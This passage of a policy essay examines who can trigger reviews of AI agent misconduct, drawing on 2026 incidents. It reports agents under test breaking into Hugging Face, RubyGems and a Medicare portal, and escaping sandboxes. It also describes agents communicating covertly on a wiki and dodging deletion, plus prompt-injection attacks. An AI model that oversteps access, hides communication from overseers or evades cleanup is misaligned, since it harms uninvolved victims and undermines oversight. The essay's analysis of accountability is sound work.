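Job applicants at least know which employer turned them down, but an agent that breaks into a computer system may harm people who have no connection with anyone who built or ran it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of several such cases in 2026. According to Cyprus Mail, Anthropic said its models had breached three companies' systems since April, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test.

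The company whose systems the agent entered is the obvious claimant. Its employees and its customers might also sue if the breach exposed their data, and its shareholders might if the share price fell. They could bring claims against the agent's developer, its deployer or the breached company, and those companies could then sue one another. That would be useful because each defendant would have a reason to show what the others did wrong.

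Most claims would probably be for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. Duty is hard to prove when, as The Business Times points out, the developer has never heard of the company whose server its model attacked. Foreseeability is a little easier, since the defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, and every publicised break-in makes the next one more foreseeable. A company that an agent attacks in 2027 may therefore have a better claim than Hugging Face. Causation may be the hardest to prove, as many in IMDA's group expected.

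According to Mondaq, a California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct did not lead to the injury or that somebody else shares the blame, so the victim has to trace the fault to a company.

A civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have difficulty meeting the Act's intent requirement, because no court has settled whose intent counts when an agent breaks in without being told to. A federal appeals court considered the Act in August in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, but the agents there were acting for human users. In an earlier Singapore case about a trading program that sold cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate, the court looked at what the programmer had intended. That approach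 suits a program that does exactly what its code specifies better than an agent that chooses its own method.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an agent's autonomy can shield everyone behind it from liability when the user gave only a general, lawful instruction and the developer supplied a tool with many lawful uses. They propose that courts treat the goals the agent pursued as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safeguards as evidence of care, and then trace each to the people responsible. This would make a victim's claim easier to argue, but only with access to detailed records of the agent.

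Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, although he worries about attacks by agents whose makers are not accountable for them. He is entitled to make that choice, but if only the injured company could start a review of the attack, his decision would leave everyone else who might face the same agents with no way to get one.

### Harms too thinly spread

This view works least well when harm is large in total but small for each person. Suppose the retailer's agent and a competitor's agent learn to keep prices high, adding $3 to each of 200,000 wardrobes. Customers lose $600,000 in total, but none would spend an afternoon claiming $3, and few would suspect anything. Other misconduct leaves hardly anyone with a loss. For example, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with thousands of posts, and its former readers would have struggled to say how it had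 harmed them.

Standing rules can exclude people even when the fault is clear. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to outside businesses could sue over the error in federal court. On that reasoning, the woman in the delivery notes would have a stronger claim to a review than someone whose number the agent copied into a draft that nobody sent, although the agent made the same mistake in both cases.

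Supporters reply that a representative can act for the whole group. The Workday applicants make this argument in their September motion, saying that the expense and complexity of the case make individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). If the judge dissolves the age collective, its members would be free to bring their own cases (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026), but presumably most of them never would.

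But a representative needs a question with the same answer for everyone in the group. Workday argues that there isn't one, because thousands of customers set up its software in different ways. The judge took the provisional view in 2025 that the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. This problem will often arise with agents, since one model may behave differently with each deployer's instructions and permissions. So a group claim suits a fault in the shared model better than a fault that depends on local settings.

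Somebody must also notice the harm before anyone can represent the group affected. Experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* suggest that lawsuits over AI hiring tools are rare partly because many applicants don't know that employers use them. And a lawyer who works for a share of the damages has little reason to take a case like the wiki's, where there may be no damages.

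Non-profit organisations can take some of the cases that lawyers don't. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a qualified non-profit to bring a complaint or a lawsuit on their behalf. EU countries may also let such organisations act without a request from anyone affected, though not to claim compensation. In a country that allows this, a privacy group could challenge the retailer's handling of delivery notes even if the woman never learned about the email. The group would not have been harmed itself, and its case would depend on what it could show about the agent's conduct.

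## Fifth view: anyone with evidence should be able to start a review

On the fifth view, a privacy group would need no special permission to challenge the retailer, because anyone with evidence could compel a review.

The customer who received the email could send it to the retailer or a regulator, and someone would have to look into it. The fourth view gives the right to start a review only to the woman in the delivery notes, who can't use it because she doesn't know the email exists.

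Many people are in her position. Someone whose data an agent copied or whose job application it rejected may never learn that an agent was involved. The knowledge needed to recognise a fault is also scattered among many people. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteer researchers kept finding new sites that stray agents had used, and Fortune (2026) describes one of the sites as a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

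Supporters conclude that a personal stake is a poor test of whether a complaint deserves a review, because an injured person may be wrong about the cause and a stranger may have the log that shows what happened. They would instead ask whether the complainant can point to a specific act that a reviewer can check. The email would pass this test, but a rumour that the retailer's agent leaks addresses would not.

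This test can be harsher than the fourth view's. The applicant who suspects that an agent rejected her for taking parental leave has a lot at stake but almost no evidence, because the employer holds the records. Under a strict evidence rule, she could not start a review. The fifth view is therefore more attractive as an addition to affected parties' rights than as a replacement for them.

### Reporting flaws from outside

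The usual model for this view is software security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's product tells the company privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The company usually has no legal duty to reply, but it knows that the researcher can publish anyway. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up the company's policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google requires reasonable notice from anyone who wants a reward but doesn't try to control what they disclose.

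Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI lags far behind software security in how flaws are reported. They propose a standard report form to help companies reproduce and sort flaws more easily. They want developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to punish the people who find them. Because the same flaw can affect several companies' models, they also want shared arrangements for passing a report to everyone who needs it. These proposals would make outside reports much harder to ignore, but a company that adopted a reporting programme voluntarily could still decide which reports to pursue.

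In March 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some reports of this kind (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI commits to sorting the submissions but sets no deadline for a decision and does not promise to investigate.

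The bounty's conditions suit a researcher better than a witness. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the flaw must be in an active product, be consistently reproducible and have a clear fix. Any accounts used as victims must be test accounts belonging to the researcher. The recipient of the email has only one message from one real shop, so he would probably not meet most of these conditions. The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify either, because it came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

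Security flaws fit such programmes more easily. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for them, and in November it raised the top payout to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers at a startup, Hacktron AI, got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. They proved it by submitting a proposed change to that code, and OpenAI held a security review and fixed the flaws. The researchers needed no stake because their evidence was so hard to dispute. Someone who thinks an agent shows poor judgement about other people's privacy will rarely have such strong proof.

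### Protection for people who test agents

To test whether the retailer's agent often leaks delivery notes, a researcher might place a dozen orders under invented names and then ask questions meant to make the agent reveal the notes. The retailer could close the accounts and threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish such testing if the tester acts in good faith, which roughly means avoiding harm and reporting what they find.

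American law gives some protection to people who test AI agents for evidence of misconduct. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test of whether a hiring agent treats parents unfairly may not count as security research.

Agents create a further difficulty because they work across several companies' systems. OpenAI can waive its own terms for people who test its products, but not the retailer's. Its bounty rules require anyone who tests an agent's connections to other companies' tools to follow those companies' terms. A researcher might therefore need permission from the developer, the deployer and the maker of a tool before testing an agent.

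None of these protections requires anyone to respond to the results. A safe harbour allows people to gather evidence, but the company that grants it can still leave their report unread.

### Staff who go to the authorities

Some evidence never leaves the company, so only its staff can report it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows employees and contractors to go to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling the company first. It forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. But it treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to other third parties as misconduct. Apparently, an employee with proof that an agent had broken into a stranger's server could take it to California's attorney general but would need permission to share it with the server's owner.

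Inside OpenAI, a report of misconduct gets a firmer response than a safety concern. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If an employee escalates a safety concern, such as unsafe behaviour by a model, the compliance team consults experts and checks that the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. So someone who reports a colleague for fraud may have a better claim to an investigation than someone who reports an agent that leaks phone numbers.

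AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, considers this the most comprehensive policy that any leading developer has published. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds no way to appeal and no commitment to the monthly updates that California law requires. AIWI also doubts that the promise against retaliation gives staff any enforceable protection beyond what statutes already provide. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers had not passed when AIWI published its assessment in January.

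The European Union's whistleblower directive places a clearer duty on authorities. When someone reports a breach they learned about through their work, the authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. An employee who reports such a breach is therefore entitled to an answer, while a member of the public who sends the same evidence under Article 85 is not. American agencies generally have more freedom not to pursue a tip.

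Whether a reporter qualifies under the directive still depends on how they got the evidence, so the directive is a kind of rule about standing. The retailer's employee would qualify, but the customer would not, because he received the email as a shopper.

### Suing on the state's behalf

Qui tam suits go much further than a right to report, because they let a private person sue on behalf of the state and keep a share of the money recovered. The main American law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War and covers fraud against the federal government.

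Suppose a hospital's billing agent charges Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, for longer appointments than patients received. The overcharge comes to $2 million, and the hospital knows about it or recklessly ignores it. A billing clerk can file a suit in secret and give the government her evidence. The Department of Justice must investigate and then tell the court whether it will take over the case. If it declines, she can continue alone.

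The court can order the hospital to pay three times the loss, or $6 million, plus a penalty for each false bill. Leaving the penalties aside, the clerk would normally receive 15% to 25% of the $6 million, or $900,000 to $1.5 million, if the government took over the case. If she won alone, she would receive 25% to 30%, or $1.5 million to $1.8 million.

The clerk doesn't need to have lost anything herself. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a private person suing under the False Claims Act can rely on the government's injury, because the Act in effect assigns them part of the government's claim. The quality and novelty of the evidence matter instead. The clerk must disclose substantially all the evidence she has, and she generally can't sue based on facts that are already public unless she was an original source of them.

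This comes close to the fifth view, but the government keeps some control. It can take over the case, and it can ask the court to dismiss it even if the clerk objects. Some judges think the government should have more control. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held the arrangement unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had upheld it.

Qui tam would be hard to extend to most misconduct by agents. The retailer's email cost the state nothing, and nobody could claim a percentage of the damage to a dormant wiki. Legislators would have to create a fine and give the complainant a share of it. That would reward people for pursuing the cases with the largest fines, which may not be the cases where a review would do the most good.

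### How Wikipedia handles bots

English Wikipedia lets anyone challenge an automated editor, or bot. Bots have long repaired links, archived discussions and reverted vandalism on the site. The bot policy sets high standards for them because they can edit much faster than people, get less scrutiny for each edit and can cause severe disruption when they malfunction.

A bot's operator must get approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers. The group usually watches a short trial first. The bot needs its own account, with a page that identifies the operator, and the operator must repair any damage the bot does. By convention, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, and all but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review them.

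Anyone who notices a problem may complain, even if the bot hasn't edited a page they care about. They start by leaving a message on the operator's public talk page. An email address or a page on another site is not enough, since a complainant might have to register or reveal their identity to use it. Operators must answer complaints as a condition of running a bot, and must do so promptly, civilly and from an account other than the bot's.

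If the bot is causing significant problems, or the operator doesn't reply and the trouble continues, the complainant can use the stop button that many bots provide. Failing that, they can ask for a block on the administrators' noticeboard, and they must tell the operator about the request. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, decide whether to block the bot. Anyone who thinks the community no longer supports a task can ask for a review of its approval, and the bot may lose that approval or face new conditions.

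The complainant can therefore compel an answer from the operator, but can only ask the administrators to act. The stop button goes further by letting a stranger impose a consequence before anyone has decided who is right. Wikipedia can accept this because its page histories are public, most bad edits are easy to reverse, and a wrongly stopped bot can start again. By contrast, the retailer's email was private and could not be unsent.

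### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In March 2026 an AI agent built on Claude began editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* says that volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI, and an editor blocked the account. The block was for creating articles without approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

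The volunteers didn't have to show that the articles had harmed anybody. That would have been difficult, since at least one was a competent summary. In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the agent conceded that it had not sought approval and that the block was fair.

The agent also accused an editor of using a slur and of harassment, partly because the editor had posted a string of characters meant to shut down agents built on Claude. It couldn't file a formal complaint while blocked, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. Editors then took away its access to its own talk page.

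This case is awkward for the fifth view. If only evidence matters, the complaint deserved to be examined, because the page history would show what the editor had written. Senator Warner's draft bill would likewise let agents complain to the FTC. But a person who complains can answer questions and face consequences for lying, and it was unclear whether any person backed this complaint. Requiring a person to adopt it would be sensible, and the agent had asked for roughly that.

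Editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on 19 March. It had ignored warnings and used connections that made it look like a household user. The account went quiet and editors blocked it, but a block cannot make a hidden operator explain the account's conduct. The same month, editors adopted a stricter guideline against AI-generated content. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, as saying that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

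A larger case followed in October, when the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It had found edits that nobody had sought approval for and that it believed came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests on practice pages, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation also attributed millions of automated requests to the agents and thought the requests might have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the Foundation but had not verified any link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

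The bot policy requires operators to take responsibility for their bots and repair any damage, but Wikipedia's editors enforce it mainly by threatening a block. That threat works on a volunteer who wants to keep a bot running, but it gives editors much less power over a company that never asked to run its agents there. They also could not have used the policy to obtain OpenAI's logs.

### What strangers don't know

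Opponents of the fifth view argue that outsiders will misread what they see. Someone who sees an agent deleting hundreds of files may be watching an authorised clean-up. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns describes resolving safety concerns as potentially "a high context endeavor" even for its own staff, and outsiders have far less context.

Supporters can reply that the stranger only asks the question, and people who know the context can answer it. Wikipedia sends most complaints to the operator first for this reason. If the clean-up was authorised, the deployer can produce the instruction, which settles the matter. Many poor reports would be a bigger problem, but one honest mistake should do little harm.

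The objection that a stranger may override the wishes of the person affected is harder to answer. Suppose the woman in the delivery notes moved house to escape a violent former partner. A review started by the customer could reveal her number and the hours she is at home to the retailer's investigators, the AI company and perhaps a regulator. She might prefer that everyone delete the email and do nothing more. Similarly, Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue OpenAI, but a stranger's complaint could still draw his company into an inquiry it hadn't asked for.

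The best reply is to separate her claim from the agent's conduct. She can decide whether to seek compensation, and she should have a say in who sees her details. But the agent may copy another neighbour's number tomorrow, and she can't waive that person's interest in a review. She also couldn't express any wish about the email if nobody told her it existed. A reviewer could hide her details, ask whether she wants to take part, and examine the agent's access to the delivery notes without her.

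That would probably work for the email, because the fault lies in what the agent could read. It would work less well if an agent had mishandled one patient's therapy records, since a reviewer might have to read them to understand what went wrong. In that case, the patient's refusal should normally outweigh a stranger's complaint, unless there is evidence that the same agent is putting other patients at risk.

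## Who notices when an agent misbehaves?

All five views depend on somebody noticing that an agent has done something wrong, so it helps to know who has noticed in practice.

In the furniture retailer's case, the customer noticed the problem, and he knew whom to call because the email came from the retailer. The main incidents of 2026 were harder to trace. Often one person saw the damage and someone else worked out whose agents had caused it, sometimes months later.

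### The incidents of 2026

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who identified the agents' owner | Who told whom, and how long after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a library of shared code: main attack on 11–12 May | RubyGems' security team and Mend, a security company, on 11–12 May | The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, by 11 September | Nightingale told the public after 123 days, and OpenAI then confirmed it |
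| German wiki: posts from 24 May | A moderator, who took the posts for spam, on 2 June | Nightingale's researchers, after finding the posts in late August | Nightingale and Reuters told the public on 4 September, after 103 days |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal: entered on 18 June | OpenAI, on 11 August | OpenAI, from its own records | OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, after 84 days |
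| Hugging Face: entered on 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, comparing evidence on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face after 9 days, and the public a day later |
| Four cases at Anthropic and one at Meta | Unclear | The developers | The developers told the public |

Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey reported for Reuters that Anthropic disclosed its fourth case on 9 September. A company's announcement shows that the company knew about an incident by that date, but not whether a victim had complained first, so the last row is weak evidence of who notices misbehaviour.

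Published figures for the other cases differ. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* reports tens of thousands of malicious packages in total, whereas TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports more than 2,000 uploads on 11 and 12 May. The lower figure is probably more accurate because it comes from researchers who studied the packages months later. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*, RubyGems removed over 500 of them, which may be why some reports mention only hundreds.

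Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives a count of 18,000 messages. The two figures are compatible because the Reuters figure is a minimum.

The 84-day figure in the Medicare case comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It seems to run from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the warning. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so the gap was 83 days by Australian dates.

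### Victims who saw an attack but not the attacker

RubyGems distributes ready-made code to people who program in Ruby. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) recounts that Maciej Mensfeld, a member of the RubyGems security team, announced on 12 May that RubyGems was dealing with a major attack and had paused new sign-ups. The team kept sign-ups closed for four days. It didn't know that the attackers were AI agents under test at OpenAI, so it couldn't ask OpenAI to stop them. After sign-ups reopened, the agents published another 88 packages, continuing until 18 June.

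The team also missed the more dangerous part of the attack. On 12 May the agents tried to steal users' access keys through a weakness that nobody discovered until July. The attempt was easy to miss among thousands of junk packages. RubyGems has found no evidence that anyone exploited the weakness, though the researchers say they can't rule it out entirely.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the AI system the company used to sort its security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company then used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safety rules on commercial models had blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, which few victims have the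 staff and hardware to do.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model was involved or who was running it. It reported the incident to the police. The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a worried customer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data.

OpenAI made the connection three days later. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted its staff to strange activity inside its research systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, but neither company had identified the culprit alone.

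The wiki's moderator had less information. On 2 June, the moderator found pages full of links on the dormant site for German programmers and cleaned them up like ordinary spam. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

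All three victims could have described the damage to a reviewer within days, but none could have said which company was responsible. A right for affected parties to start a review would have been of little use to them at that stage if the complaint had to name that company.

### Outsiders who connected the cases

Nightingale's researchers found the wiki in late August without a complaint to prompt them, while searching the internet for traces of other agents after the Hugging Face attack. About half the agents there had given themselves names that suggested a link with OpenAI. In September, Nightingale compared the wiki with the attack on RubyGems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two groups of agents had fetched 49 of the same files, and that hundreds of the packages in the RubyGems attack had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author.

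RubyGems' security team and the wiki's moderator each had part of this evidence, but neither had any reason to look at the other's site. Earlier, only the AI company seemed able to see one fault across many customers. In this case outsiders compared the sites, which they could do because the agents had left traces in public.

OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident only after Nightingale had published. It said that its agents had used the platform for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information, although the campaign included an attempt to steal keys. Nightingale understood from conversations with people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after two other incidents, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact the victim. Both explanations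 weigh against leaving reviews to developers.

In the wiki's case, OpenAI had already known for weeks. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite four people familiar with the matter who said some investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged any investigation.

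OpenAI may have noticed even earlier. The agents' activity on the wiki fell to zero on 22 June, and Willison presumes that the company had shut them down, though the test may simply have ended. Another burst of edits on 1 and 2 July suggests that the fix was incomplete, if OpenAI did intervene in June.

Other volunteers soon joined the search. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave Nightingale's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours he shared sites the original report had missed. A group he belongs to says it has traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, though nobody has independently confirmed much of it or connected most of the sites to a company.

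Some of this evidence was already public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests contained someone's access key for an FBI database of published crime figures. The page meant little until people knew what to look for.

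### A break-in that the victim missed

In June, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a Medicare statistics website run by the government agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme. The model read internal files, but Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. OpenAI's models also got into systems at three other Australian public bodies.

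Services Australia did not notice the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect it. If only victims could start a review, this one would have had to wait until OpenAI told the victim about the breach.

OpenAI found the break-in while checking records of earlier tests and training. It started that check because of the Hugging Face incident, which Hugging Face had noticed first. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, a fire alarm at one company led to a police patrol at another, and the patrol found a break-in that had set off no alarm. The case supports having both kinds of oversight rather than choosing one.

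Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, Australian time. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about it.

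OpenAI was unaware of the problem for the first 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, and aware of it for the last 29. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts" in the meantime. A legal duty to warn victims promptly might have removed most of the 29 days, but only closer monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the first 54.

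The email also seems to have been wrong in saying that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords. By the end of September, according to Anews, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed some. First accounts of security incidents often need correcting, and this one may have been an honest mistake. But for two weeks Services Australia had little information beyond its own inquiries and the word of the company whose model had broken in. OpenAI apologised for the access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

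### Alerts that nobody acted on

OpenAI also had earlier warnings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Its technical report records that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a test in which agents were using an internal system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

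A further warning came in between, on 5 July. After the same internal system had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the system offline and tightened its settings, and tests of this kind resumed on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

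Supporters of the second view say that developers are best placed to interpret what their agents do. In July OpenAI had the logs, the alerts and the experts, but still didn't recognise that an attack was coming. The signals look clearer in hindsight than they were, since a company that runs huge numbers of tests must see a lot of strange behaviour that turns out not to matter. Still, employees saw the messages in May and June, which no outsider could have seen. If one of those employees had been able to compel a review, it might have begun before the attack.

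### Who exposes corporate fraud

AI agents have been causing incidents on this scale for less than a year, but people have studied human misconduct in companies for much longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. No single group dominated. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, and the media and industry regulators for about 13% each. Auditors accounted for only 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, for 7%, even though it is their job to watch company accounts.

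The agent cases show a similar mixture. Industry regulators and journalists often come across fraud while doing something else, much as Nightingale's researchers found the RubyGems connection after studying a wiki. Access to information mattered, and so did incentives. In health care, where employees can bring qui tam suits and keep part of the money, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

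The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. These are mostly frauds against an employer, such as when a clerk invents suppliers and pays them. Of the 1,921 cases in *Occupational Fraud 2024*, 43% were discovered through a tip, about three times as many as through internal audit, the next most common method. Just over half the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and suppliers. The share of frauds found through tips had stayed close to 40% for more than a decade.

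So even organisations that employ auditors rely heavily on people who happen to see something. That supports giving employees and outsiders a way to start a review, as the fourth and fifth views would, but it does not show that tips should replace audits. Frauds are usually found through tips partly because auditors check samples, while colleagues who sit near each other see each other every day.

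A clerk who invents suppliers has colleagues who might wonder how she paid for her new car, but an AI agent working overnight through someone else's servers may have no colleagues nearby and leave only logs. The ACFE's figures may therefore overstate how much tips would reveal about agents. But software keeps more complete records than a clerk does, and a company can have other software read all of them, which is how the Medicare break-in came to light. I expect routine inspection to find a larger share of misconduct by agents than by people, but nobody has the figures to show it yet.

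### Two complaints in New York

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens job applicants. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use such software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates about the software.

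The New York State Comptroller's office audited that enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). Between July 2023 and June 2025, the department received two complaints. It also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Candidates probably didn't know they had anything to complain about, which would explain why there were only two complaints in two years. The auditors' findings make it unlikely that employers were obeying the law. An employer that breaks the law by not disclosing its screening tool also keeps candidates from learning that the tool exists, so they don't know to complain.

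The complaints system also worked badly. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The city would have received more than two complaints if calls had been routed correctly, so that count is not a fair measure of what a good complaints system could achieve.

Inspection can also miss problems. When the department inspected the 32 companies, it found one problem where the auditors found 17. Inspection is of limited value if the inspectors don't understand what they are looking at, and the auditors thought the department needed more technical expertise.

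The 17 are also only potential violations of the duties to test, publish and notify, and they don't show that any tool treated candidates unfairly. An outsider can't easily tell whether the law covers a particular tool, because that depends on how much weight the employer gives its results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators search for the required information at 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, but couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them.

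### The incidents that nobody has noticed

Any count of who noticed an incident leaves out the incidents that nobody noticed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that about two-thirds of corporate fraud normally goes undetected. The estimate comes from comparing how much fraud emerged at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with how much emerged at other companies. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely.

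Nobody has a similar estimate for AI agents, although one might be possible if developers and outsiders published comparable lists of incidents. Suppose a developer's review finds 20 incidents, and outsiders searching separately find 10, including 4 that the developer also found. If the developer finds about 4 in 10 of all incidents, its 20 would imply a total of about 50. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches are more likely to find the incidents that are easiest to notice.

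The known cases were easy to notice because they involved thousands of packages, edits or automated actions, and most left traces on public websites. A single email containing a neighbour's phone number would never have prompted a search like Nightingale's. OpenAI's prominence in the table may also be misleading. Its agents may have misbehaved more often than others, but some also put the company's name in their usernames, and researchers who had found one group knew what to search for next. The sites that nobody has connected to a company could involve agents that left no such label.

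Most of the incidents also came from developers' own tests and training, where one company filled all three roles, so no separate business or customer could notice when an agent departed from its instructions. The models often ran without product safeguards, and OpenAI says the monitoring in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Agents in ordinary use may therefore break into other companies' systems less often. More people, such as the employee who runs the retailer's agent and the customer who opens its email, might also notice smaller mistakes.

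## Can an outsider find the responsible party and the evidence?

A right to start a review is useless to an outsider who has nobody to complain to. RubyGems and Hugging Face were at first in this position. An outsider needs to know which agent acted and for whom, and somebody must have kept a record of what the agent did.

The customer who received the furniture retailer's email is better placed than most outsiders to find the responsible party, since the shop's name is at the top of the email. But he has no right to search the computer that holds the log that would explain the disclosure.

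### An agent that nobody claimed

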